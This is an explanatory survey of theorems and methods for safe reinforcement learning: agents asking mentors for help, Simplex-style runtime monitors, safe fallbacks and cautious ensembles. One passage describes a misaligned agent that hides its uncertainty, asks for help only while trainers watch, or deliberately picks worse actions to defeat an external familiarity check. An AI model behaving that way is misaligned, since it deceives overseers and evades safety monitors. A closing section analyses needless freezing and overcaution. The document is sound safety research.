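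Ebtekar and Cohen proved that a simple unprecedented event can happen only while a mentor is in control. Their bound is tighter than the one from 2020. They also gave a limit on how slowly the agent learns. Over T steps, the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3).

To learn at this rate, the agent also hands control to a mentor for long stretches that start at random times. Under the schedule in the theorem, with a discount factor of 0.99, a mentor would still choose about 70% of the actions around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth. The agent needs a mentor available whenever its best policy looks too dangerous. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every catastrophe, but must know a safe action to take at that moment.

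## Proofs that asking for help can prevent irreparable errors

An agent that asks for help needs a rule for when to ask and a way to apply the answer to other situations. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent uses its list of world-models for both, but their theorem doesn't bound how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Other researchers have proved limits on both the reward an agent loses and the number of questions it asks, in environments where a single action can do permanent damage.

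### Advisors who never enter a trap

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies environments with finitely many states, some of which are *traps*. Once an agent enters a trap, even perfect behaviour cannot recover the lost reward. At each step the agent either chooses an action itself or delegates the choice to an advisor. When it delegates, it observes the advisor's action and what happens next.

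Kosoy assumes that the advisor is "ε-sane". Such an advisor never takes an action that reduces the reward obtainable in the long run, and in every state it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε. This is a fairly low standard. Suppose ten safe roads lead to a hospital and one of them is the fastest. An advisor who picks a road at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated would be as slow as the advisor, but Kosoy's agent learns to take the fastest road.

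The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. The agent then does the following:

1. At regular intervals, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and plan as though it were true.
2. Before each planned action, check whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take it. If so, delegate. Otherwise, take the action.
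3. Update the probabilities after each step by Bayes' rule.
4. Drop any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

Step 2 works because a sane advisor takes only safe actions. In Heaven or Hell, one hypothesis is that action 1 is safe and the advisor takes it, and the other is that action 2 is safe and the advisor takes it. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, under the other the advisor would never take the planned action, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice rules out one hypothesis, and the agent never has to delegate again. With more hypotheses, each delegation still provides a minimum amount of information on average, and since the agent has only a finite amount to learn, this limits how often it delegates.

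Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. Kosoy proved that total regret against the best possible policy grows no faster than H^(3/4), and that the number of delegations grows like H^(1/4). If H is 100 million, H^(3/4) is 1 million and H^(1/4) is 100, ignoring constant factors. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees nothing unless the agent looks at least 28 million steps ahead, even if the unspecified constant in the proof is only 1.

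The agent drops hypotheses in step 4 because it would otherwise have to delegate whenever even a very unlikely one ruled out its plan. But it may drop the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1), and then enter a trap. In Kosoy's theorem, η shrinks as H grows.

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) considers a different kind of help. The agent specifies a policy and requests a *roll-out*, which shows what would happen if it followed that policy from the current state. The helper doesn't have to know which actions are good, but must be able to find out where they lead without causing the damage, for instance with an accurate simulator. In a large class of environments with traps, the agent's regret over T steps is of order √T, and the requested roll-outs total only about log T steps. For a million steps, that is 1,000 and 14, before constants.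 However, the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that in the worst case this makes both quantities grow in proportion to T.

Both results assume a finite number of states, so an agent that runs long enough can get help in every one. A robot with a camera, however, has to apply each answer to states that only resemble the one it asked about.

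### Payoffs as chances of avoiding catastrophe

Plaut, Zhu and Russell allow infinitely many states but give the agent a simpler goal, which is to avoid catastrophe. By "catastrophe" they mean any irreparable error. At each step t the agent observes an input xₜ, such as a camera image, and either chooses an action yₜ or asks a mentor, whose action it then takes. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened so far. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. If πᵐ is the mentor's policy,

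regret = ∏ μₜ(xₜ, πᵐ(xₜ)) − ∏ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

Small losses at each step lower the product of the payoffs much more than their average. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has a 90% chance of getting through 100 steps, a 37% chance of getting through 1,000, and about a 0.005% chance of getting through 10,000.

The usual no-regret standard is too weak for this problem. If the risks an agent takes over T steps add up to √T, the average risk per step approaches zero as T grows, but over a million steps the risks add up to 1,000, and catastrophe is practically certain. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the total regret to approach zero as T grows. This means that an agent that will run for longer has to be more careful from the start, not that the danger fades during a run.

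The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

### Local generalisation

To learn about one input from an answer about another, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalisation*. There must be a constant L such that, for any two inputs x and x′,

| μₜ(x, πᵐ(x)) − μₜ(x, πᵐ(x′)) | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

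The left side compares two actions in situation x, the one the mentor would take in x and the one the mentor would take in x′. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.1 apart, using the mentor's action from x′ raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 5 percentage points.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption of local generalisation with a medical example. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray and an otherwise similar 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a description that recorded only the size in millimetres would violate the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart.

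An assumption like this is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's action were certain to cause catastrophe, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that no agent can do this with a limited number of questions, even under the conditions their main theorem relies on.

### How an agent can fail with a perfect mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that, even with local generalisation and a perfect mentor, an agent whose number of questions is sublinear in T can face environments where the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

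The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe. The risk of the other action rises from zero at the edges of the section to L/(2f) in the middle. Both actions are safe at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation, and an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

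Suppose L is 1 and the agent asks 100 questions in a million steps. If there are 10,000 sections, the agent asks no questions in at least 99% of them and can only guess there. Each wrong guess has at most a 0.005% chance of causing catastrophe, and the average is 0.0025%. But the agent makes about half a million wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell chose a number of sections large enough that most contain no request for help, but small enough that the mistakes add up. With a million sections, each mistake would be so slight that an agent that was wrong at every step would still have about a 78% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

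### When the mentor's policy is learnable

In that construction, the mentor's policy can switch between actions in any pattern at all. The positive result rules this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class that is not too complex. Two standard measures of complexity are involved:

- The *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best possible learner to make, if the learner sees the right answer after every guess.
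- The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of two actions.

The set of possible safe limits for a drug dose has a VC dimension of 1. A single dose could be safe or unsafe, but if one dose is unsafe, every higher dose is too, so two doses cannot have every combination of labels. The Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary that chooses the doses can make the learner err indefinitely.

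The theorem covers any class with a finite Littlestone dimension. It also covers classes with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are *smooth*, meaning each input comes at random from a distribution that is not too concentrated in any region. The same conditions make ordinary online learning possible when no mistake is catastrophic.

The algorithm adds a familiarity check to an ordinary learner. In the version by Plaut and colleagues, each step goes as follows:

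1. The learner proposes an action.
2. Among the unfamiliar states where it has already asked for help, the agent finds the nearest one in which the mentor took that action.
3. If that state is more than a distance r away, or there is no such state, the agent asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action.

The agent also asks at random on about k of the T steps, and uses these answers to correct the learner.

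If the agent acts without asking, the mentor took the same action in some state within a distance r. By local generalisation, the action is then at most Lr less safe than the mentor's own choice. So if the learner makes M mistakes, the regret is at most

L × r × M

The random questions keep M small, and the familiarity check limits the damage from each mistake. The table shows how these two effects combine when a single number describes each state and L is 1. It leaves out constants and a factor that depends on the complexity of the class and the logarithm of T.

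| | 100 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity threshold, r | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Random questions, k | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Questions about unfamiliar states | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Mistakes by the learner, M | 100 | 1,000 |
| Added risk of catastrophe | 1% | 0.1% |

In the longer run, the agent makes ten times as many mistakes, but each is a hundred times less dangerous. It asks on 0.1% of steps instead of 1%. Over a trillion steps, the original algorithm by Plaut, Zhu and Russell would ask about ten times as many questions and add a tenth as much risk.

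### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent can avoid irreparable errors and still be useless, like a car that never leaves the garage. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can avoid such errors while also earning high reward and gradually ceasing to need help, in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets. Earlier work by Plaut, Zhu and Russell had left open whether this was possible.

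Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each then follows its own policy. If the mentor reaches heaven and the agent reaches hell, the agent's regret is T − 1. This definition is stricter than the one in Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem, which compares the two policies from whatever situation the agent has reached.

The proof consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to another:

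1. Start with an ordinary learner that finds out the mentor's action after every step. Let it find out on only k randomly chosen steps out of T. Its regret is then at most T/k times the limit for a run of k steps with full information.
2. Add the familiarity check. The resulting agent avoids catastrophe almost as well as the mentor.
3. Run the same agent in an MDP without changing it. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times the limit on its regret in the catastrophe problem, with that regret measured as a sum of payoff differences.

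The third reduction is surprising, since an agent can avoid catastrophe in a particular environment and still earn nothing. It works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. The guarantee therefore covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. For example, the payoff could be the probability that the next state belongs to some chosen set. An agent that does almost as well as the mentor for every such set must visit states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor. The car in the garage does not meet this condition for sets of states on the road, because it never reaches them.

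Plaut and colleagues then split the regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. The first loss introduces the factor of T, because one mistake can reduce the reward at every later step.

If n numbers describe each state, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly like

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Dividing by T leaves T^(−1/(2n+2)), which shrinks towards zero as T grows. Both therefore become negligible per step, even though their totals keep growing.

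This agent learns only from the mentor's answers and ignores its rewards, so the theorem guarantees only that it will match the mentor. Kosoy's agent can eventually do much better than its advisor, but it needs a finite list of hypotheses and an advisor who never enters a trap.

### How many questions the agent needs

Suppose an agent asks a mentor for help whenever no earlier question lies within 0.1. Any two questions are then more than 0.1 apart, so on a line of length 1 the agent can ask at most 10 times. In a square with sides of length 1, it may need 100 questions or more, because a grid of 10 by 10 points leaves each point more than 0.1 from the others. In ten dimensions the same kind of grid has 10¹⁰ points, and a mentor answering one question per second would need over 300 years to cover them all.

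The real algorithm may ask somewhat more often because it checks only earlier states where the mentor took the proposed action, so each action needs its own set of questions. Two questions can also be close together if the learner proposed the wrong action, so the proof uses the limit on mistakes to count those cases separately.

The guarantee also improves more slowly as the number of dimensions n grows, because the exponent (2n+1)/(2n+2) rises from 0.75 for n = 1 to about 0.95 for n = 10. The table shows the share of steps on which the agent asks for help, ignoring constant factors. The bound on regret per step shrinks at the same rate.

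| Steps | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.2% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.6% | 39% |
| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 28% |

To reduce the share to 1%, an agent needs 100 million steps in one dimension and 10⁴⁴ steps in ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, although a good description of a scene might need far fewer.

Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same exponent in 2012 for agents that can recover from every error. This suggests that the slow rate comes more from learning in a continuous state space than from the danger of irreparable errors. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial dataset could help a lot, because the mentor would no longer have to cover the whole space by answering questions.

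Computing time is another obstacle. The example algorithm keeps a weight for every policy in a finite set that approximates the whole class. For a class with a VC dimension of 5 and a million-step run, the standard upper bound on the size of this set is about 10³⁸ policies. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### If the measure of familiarity is wrong

The agent does not need to know L or how the description of a state works, but it must calculate exactly how far each new state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution states, which nobody knows how to build. Existing detectors miss some changes that matter.

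The proof tolerates some errors in the distance measure. If the measured distances are up to ten times too small, each mistake is at most ten times as dangerous, so an added risk of 1% becomes at most 10%. But the proof gives no such limit if the measure misses something important altogether. For example, a coffee robot whose distance measure ignored vases would reach straight across a worktop with a vase on it without asking for help.

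Near-misses are difficult even for a good distance measure. Plaut gives the example of two vehicles that come within inches of each other. This is physically almost the same as a collision, but only the collision is irreparable. Assumptions like local generalisation do not capture this difference well because they limit how quickly the risk can change with distance. They also give the agent no way to learn from a close call, although people often do.

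### What the mentor has to provide

All the guarantees from Plaut and colleagues are relative to the mentor. If the mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

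The mentor also has to follow a fixed policy and answer immediately. A human driver who gets tired or needs ten seconds to understand the traffic does not meet these conditions. A new agent has no stored answers, so it asks for help in almost every state.

A mentor who is competent when acting alone may be less competent when taking over from the agent. Suppose an agent has half built a chemical plant to a design its mentor does not understand. The mentor might never have started such a project, and may not know how to stop it safely. The agent could leave a written explanation of its plan, but this would help only if the mentor could understand it.

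Help is easier to provide if somebody can undo the damage afterwards. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), the agent can ask a person to reset its environment after an error it cannot reverse itself, such as a robot arm pushing an object out of its own reach. The theorems by Kosoy and by Plaut and colleagues deal with the harder case, where help has to come before the mistake.

### Agents that would rather not ask

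In these theorems, the agent asks for help because its algorithm requires it to. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent, one whose goals differ from what its designers intended, would probably hide its uncertainty instead.

Plaut replies that asking for help is part of the training that aligns an agent, which may continue after deployment, and is not a way to catch misaligned agents later. An agent that is still unsure of its true objective has a reason to ask.

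Suppose the coffee robot estimates a 20% chance that the owner treasures the vase. Sweeping the vase aside is worth −10 if the owner treasures it and 1 otherwise. Reaching around it is worth 0.5 in both cases, and asking subtracts 0.1. Sweeping is worth −1.2 on average. If the robot asks first and then picks the better action, it can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.8, so asking is the best choice. But a robot that is certain that only speed matters values sweeping at 1 and asking at 0.9, so it will not ask.

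Plaut offers the agent in the no-regret theorem as an example of the approach. That agent has no objective of its own that could conflict with the mentor's, because it learns what to do only from the mentor's answers. The theorem assumes such an agent but does not prove that training would produce one. Plaut also describes the move from supervised to unsupervised settings as itself a distribution shift. An agent could ask for help only when its trainers were watching, and they could not detect this from its behaviour in training.

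An engineer could try to get round the problem by running the familiarity check outside the learned part of the system, where the learner could not switch it off. The damage from each unassisted action would then be at most Lr, regardless of the learner's goals. But the theorem also requires the learner to make few mistakes. In the run of 100 million steps above, a learner that deliberately chose the worse action in every familiar state could add a risk of up to 0.01% at almost every step, which would make a catastrophe practically certain.

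## What to do when no action is obviously safe

The guarantees for asking for help depend on a mentor who answers immediately. An agent that has no mentor, or is still waiting for an answer, needs a fallback policy, and many theorems assume that a safe fallback exists.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency in which several obvious fallbacks would have failed. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft radioed the student three times to recover. At the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level, pulled up and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

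The controller that failed here was a person, but a faulty learned controller in the same dive would have posed the same problem. Leaving the controls alone would have caused a crash, and the pilot could not take over.

### Five possible defaults

| Default | Condition that makes it safe | Case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The situation does not get worse by itself | An aircraft in a dive |
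| Continue the baseline policy | The baseline copes well with states like this one | An older coffee program that has never met a vase |
| Slow down | Harm grows with speed, and the extra time is useful | An aeroplane that needs airspeed to stay up |
| Return to a state known to be safe | A route back exists and is itself safe | A surgeon who has already removed an organ |
| Hand over control | Someone alert and competent can take over in time | A pilot who has passed out |

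Researchers often measure an agent's side effects against doing nothing, because that baseline is easy to specify. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) argue that it is a poor baseline when doing nothing leads to a bad result. They suggest comparing the agent's effects with an earlier state instead, and discouraging actions it cannot reverse. In one of their test environments, the agent can take a short route that pushes a box where it can't be moved back, or a longer route that leaves the box movable, so the agent can still return to the starting state.

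A default can be safe at one moment and unsafe the next. A car can stop safely in a car park but not on a level crossing, and a robotaxi that stops in traffic may create a new hazard. A surgical robot halfway through an operation can neither wait while the patient bleeds nor undo the incision. It may have to carry on until the patient is stable and then hand over to a doctor, which is possible only if someone has arranged for the doctor to be there. Plaut describes such an arrangement, in which a doctor supervises robotic surgeons and can take over in difficult cases.

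Because no single default action is safe in every state, designers need a way to check before each action that some fallback will still work afterwards.

### Safe sets and backup controllers

Control engineers distinguish between a state that breaks no safety rule and a state from which the system can go on obeying the rules. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, so it is in the *constraint set*, the states that satisfy every rule. But it is outside the *safe set*, because it can no longer stop in time. If the car's speed is v and its brakes can slow it at a rate a, it is in the safe set only if

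distance to wall ≥ v² / 2a

A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, can stop within two feet only if it is moving at no more than about 7 miles per hour. If the car is two feet from an obstacle and moving faster than that, no action is safe, so it must brake before it gets that close.

The *Simplex architecture* builds this check into a control system. *GURU* (2026) traces it to work by Sha in 2001. It combines a primary controller, which can be an unverified neural network, with a simpler backup controller and a monitor. One version works as follows at each step:

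1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that would follow.
3. The monitor simulates the backup controller from that predicted state.
4. If the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a *backup set*, where the system can remain safely for as long as necessary, the proposed action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup controller acts.

Suppose a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor checks it every half-second. At 40 metres from the wall, another half-second at the same speed would leave 30 metres, so the monitor lets the car continue. At 30 metres, it would leave only 20, so the backup controller brakes and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

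The proof is short. The system must start in a state from which the backup works, and the monitor then allows only actions after which the backup will still work. When the monitor rejects an action, it runs a backup that it has already checked. The proof doesn't depend on any property of the primary controller, so engineers can retrain that controller without repeating the proof. Such a monitor is another form of shield.

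Backup sets differ between machines. A car can stop in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft usually cannot stop, but it can fly in circles, and a spacecraft can coast along an orbit that stays clear of nearby objects. Doing nothing may therefore be safe once the machine has reached its backup set, even if it would have been disastrous before then.

### What a verified fallback requires

Engineers use Simplex with learned controllers because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies of the same network tend to share design faults, which is a reason to use a different kind of algorithm as the backup.

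The guarantee depends on an accurate model of how the machine moves. If the road in the example is icy and the brakes can slow the car by only 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop. A monitor that uses a dry-road model would start braking 30 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at nearly 17 metres per second. Engineers can instead require the backup to work under every plausible level of grip. This is pessimism again, and it means the car has to start braking much earlier.

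Another approach is to limit the total risk over a run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does this using a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty. Suppose the agent starts in a region where the backup can keep it safe. At each step t, the shield allows an action only if the backup could return the agent to that region with probability at least 1 − εₜ. The total risk is then at most the sum of the εₜ. To keep that sum below 1% over 1,000 steps, the average εₜ must be below 0.001%. Unlike the fixed threshold that Galesloot and colleagues used, this method accounts for accumulated risk.

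The backup controller does not always have to be verified in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this. If the backup proposes an unsafe path, the system follows the last path that passed the check. In one case study, neural network controllers prevented collisions among groups of simulated F-16s even though they occasionally produced unsafe commands. *RECREG* (2026) trains the backup policy alongside the main one. Its guarantee requires a correct estimate of which states the backup can handle, and early in training its shield may let unsafe actions through.

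A monitor also needs reliable information. Hobbs and colleagues note that a faulty navigation reading could make the F-16 system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore checks its own inputs and does not intervene when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

Sometimes no manoeuvre satisfies every rule. An aircraft may be about to hit the ground and also about to leave the area where it is allowed to fly. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, so the aircraft may leave its permitted area to avoid a crash. This approach is workable, but someone has to rank the dangers in advance.

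For the coffee robot, writing the rules is the harder problem. If nobody has specified that vases matter, its constraint set includes states with a broken vase on the floor, so the monitor would let the robot sweep the vase aside and the backup controller would never act.

### When a single mistake can cost any amount

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that starts with a safe fallback and has to learn when to use it. At each step the agent observes an input, described by n numbers, and either *commits*, which means following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit on how negative the reward can be. An agent that abstains does not find out what reward committing would have given.

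The farther an input is from a fixed point called the origin, the less familiar it is. Liaw and Plaut assume that the reward for committing is greater than 0 at the origin. They also assume, much like local generalisation, that the average rewards for committing on two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between them. This assumption limits only how quickly rewards can fall as inputs become less familiar, whereas other theorems with a safe fallback usually limit how much harm one step can do.

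Standard bandit algorithms try every action at least once, and Liaw and Plaut prove that this can lead to infinite expected regret. Suppose the chance that an input lies further than r from the origin is 1/r for any r above 1, so the average distance is infinite. If the reward for committing is 1 − L × distance, an agent that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret.

Caution does not help if every input is very unfamiliar. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 steps, every input is 1,000 from the origin, and L is 1. Committing always gives a reward of either 1 or −999, and the two cases are equally likely. An agent that never commits has an expected regret of 500, because half the time it misses a reward of 1 at every step. If it commits even once, it has at least an even chance of losing 999, so its expected regret is at least 499.5. This resembles Heaven or Hell with an exit.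 The exit lets the agent avoid the disaster, but the agent still cannot learn which case it is in without risking a loss about as large as the total reward available in the run.

For inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm with sublinear regret:

1. Before the run, draw a trusted region around the origin with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of steps, and divide it into small boxes.
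2. If an input falls outside the region, abstain.
3. If it falls inside, commit unless the results from that box already show that committing there is harmful.

The test in step 3 adds a margin of error to the average reward observed in the box, and the agent abstains only if the total is still below 0. The agent is therefore optimistic about each box inside the trusted region. Its caution comes from the region's boundary, which limits how much reward it can lose through one mistake. With L = 1 and a million steps, the radius is about 14, so the agent loses at most about 14 per mistake in a run that could earn up to a million.

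The region's boundary stays fixed during a run, even if the agent does well near it. An agent with a longer run starts with a larger region because it can tolerate larger mistakes. Liaw and Plaut suggest widening the region around boxes where the agent gets good results, but leave this to future work.

Their bound on expected regret has two parts. Leaving out constants, it is

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance > ln T)

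The first part is the regret from learning inside the region, and the second is the reward the agent may miss outside it. Both become negligible per step as T grows, but this can take many steps. With one number per input and a million steps, the first part alone is about 1.9 million. An agent that always abstained would have a regret of at most a million, so the bound is not useful at that length. At a billion steps, it falls to 43% of such an agent's maximum regret. With two numbers per input, a million-step run has about 600,000 boxes, which leaves fewer than two steps per box on average.

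The theorem also requires the agent to know T, L and the level of noise in its rewards. More importantly, it assumes that the agent's choices never affect later inputs, so no action can lead the agent into a trap. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model, a long enough run can make up for any error. A loss of a million is ruinous in a run of a million steps but hardly matters in a run of a trillion.

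The strongest assumption is that abstaining always gives a reward of 0. In practice, abstaining could mean following any fallback policy known to be safe, such as flying in circles, but the surgical robot may have no such policy. The theorem shows how to learn when to use a fallback, but it assumes that a safe one is already available.

### Learning which action is cautious

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, asked whether an agent could find the cautious action by itself. They point out that a KWIK learner can detect when it does not know something, but its designers must still decide what it should do next.

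The researchers' simplest task uses pictures of handwritten digits. The agent has eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and give a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always gives 0.25, and the researchers think of it as asking for help, although the agent is given only its number. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent is shown pictures of clothing and gets no further rewards to learn from. The eleventh action is now the sensible choice, because no digit is correct, but a greedy learner chose it less than 2% of the time. A greedy learner takes the action with the highest predicted reward, so it misses the eleventh action if even one of its other ten predictions is too high.

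The cautious agent uses 2,000 neural networks, each of which learns to predict the reward for every action. They train on the same digits but start from different random settings and see the examples in different orders. The agent then chooses its policy with a method called *k-of-N*:

1. Draw N networks from the 2,000.
2. Calculate how much reward the current policy would earn according to each.
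3. Average the predictions of the k networks that give the policy the lowest values.
4. Shift the policy towards actions that would do better according to that average.
5. Repeat 100 times with new draws.

If k equals N, the agent maximises its average predicted reward. If k is 1 and N is large, it prepares for something close to the worst case. Suppose three networks make these predictions about a picture of a boot:

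| | Call it a 5 | Call it a 0 | Eleventh action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Network B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Network C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Lowest | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Calling the boot a 5 has the highest average predicted reward across the networks, but the eleventh action has the highest worst-case prediction. Predictions for the digits vary between networks because nothing in training determined the reward for labelling a boot, while predictions for the eleventh action are similar because its reward never depended on the picture. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) explain in an earlier version of the paper that training usually favours small weights. The weights that link the picture to this action therefore shrink towards zero, and the prediction stays near 0.25 whatever the picture shows.

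When the agent chose a policy for one picture at a time with k = 1 and N = 20, it took the eleventh action on 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters, which were 46 and 69 times the greedy learner's rates. The letters on which it did not take that action were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". On ordinary digits, even the most cautious agents took the eleventh action less than 2% of the time, and every agent scored at least 96.9%.

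The effect was much weaker when the agent had to choose one policy for all the pictures. The rate fell to 29% for clothing and about 6% for letters. The method then picks the networks that are most pessimistic about the collection as a whole, and these may still be optimistic about an individual picture.

### Harder tasks and their limits

In the next task, no action has a constant reward. The ten actions are numbered 0 to 9, and action a earns a reward of a + 1 if it is correct and −(a + 2)/9 if it is wrong. A wrong answer loses about 0.22 for action 0 and 1.22 for action 9. On clothing, the most cautious agents chose lower-numbered actions than the less cautious agents, although nobody had told them that low numbers were safer.

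Mohammedalamen and colleagues then added a help action that gives a reward of 0.05 when a signal shows that help is available and −1.22 when it is not. When help was available, the cautious agents used this action much more than the others. When help was unavailable, they never chose it and switched to low-numbered actions. A rule that always asked for help on unfamiliar pictures would have failed here, since asking is the worst choice when no help is available.

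The final task is a simple driving game on a grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each space the car moves forward and loses 2 for each space it travels off the road. Hitting an obstacle reduces the reward by twice the car's speed. The agent can see two spaces ahead but can drive at up to three spaces per step. Obstacles appear only beside the road in training but can also appear on it in the test.

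Agents that maximised their average predicted reward almost always drove at full speed, as they had in training. The cautious agents drove more slowly because some of their networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one beside it. They hit fewer obstacles, and at lower speeds.

The method would have failed here if none of the networks had generalized from the roadside to the road, because the agent would have had no reason to slow down. Young's work shows that several networks can agree while the true uncertainty remains. The method also needs enough training data to find the safe action. In a version of the digit task with slightly noisy rewards, 600 training digits were too few for the networks to learn that the eleventh action was reliable. Preparing for worse cases made the agent more cautious with 6,000 digits but not with 600.

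The experiments have other limits. The researchers judged caution from the agents' behaviour because they had not defined a reward for labelling a boot. The agents were also uncertain only about rewards and knew exactly how their actions would change the state, whereas a real driver on ice does not know how far the car will slide. Each picture experiment took about 50 hours on a graphics processor, and the method has to evaluate policies exactly, which is practical only in small environments.

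Mohammedalamen and colleagues therefore don't assume that designers know which action is safe, but the agent can still only find a comparatively safe action if one exists. Like other forms of pessimism, k-of-N doesn't help in Heaven or Hell. An agent that had learned to slow down on roads might also slow down in an aircraft, unless its training had taught it about stalling.

### Can an agent be too cautious?

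A common objection to all these methods is that a cautious agent may freeze. The danger is clearest in an agent that rejects any plan about which its own predictions conflict. Suppose the coffee robot predicts a reward for each part of a plan and scores the whole plan by its lowest prediction. Serving coffee is worth 5, but a possible splash on the worktop is worth −1. An ordinary robot would average these to 2 and make the coffee. The cautious robot scores the plan at −1 and stands still, which is worth 0. It may never make coffee, since almost every useful plan has some drawback.

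The designers could allow only plans that score above −2. The robot would then make coffee but refuse to reach past a vase if it gave that part of the plan a value of −3. However, it would also refuse to smother a burning pan with a clean cloth if it valued the spoiled cloth at −3. Standing still has to be exempt from the veto, or the robot might have no permitted action. But this exemption again assumes that standing still is safe, when it could be the worst choice while the pan burns.

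A better rule counts the cost of the fallback as well. If p is the chance that continuing leads to harm, h is the cost of that harm and c is the cost of the fallback, an agent that wants the lowest average cost should fall back when

p > c / h

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, a car that can stop safely should do so when continuing carries more than a 0.01% risk of a crash. On a motorway where stopping has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash, that threshold rises to 0.11%. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent may not know either risk. If it assumes the worst about continuing, it should assume the worst about stopping too, or the comparison will always favour stopping.

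Designers of real safety systems already make this trade-off. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 system with lift doors. A lift can reopen its doors needlessly without much harm, because people can take the stairs, but it must not miss a person in the way. A false alarm in the F-16 could interrupt a mission, and one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The system's designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot.

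The designers used a 1995 study to decide how late the system should act. In the study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. An automatic recovery counts as a nuisance if it begins with 1.5 seconds or more to spare. The system can wait this long because it has an accurate model of the aircraft and one well-tested manoeuvre. A coffee robot that has never encountered a vase has neither, so it would have to be cautious much sooner.

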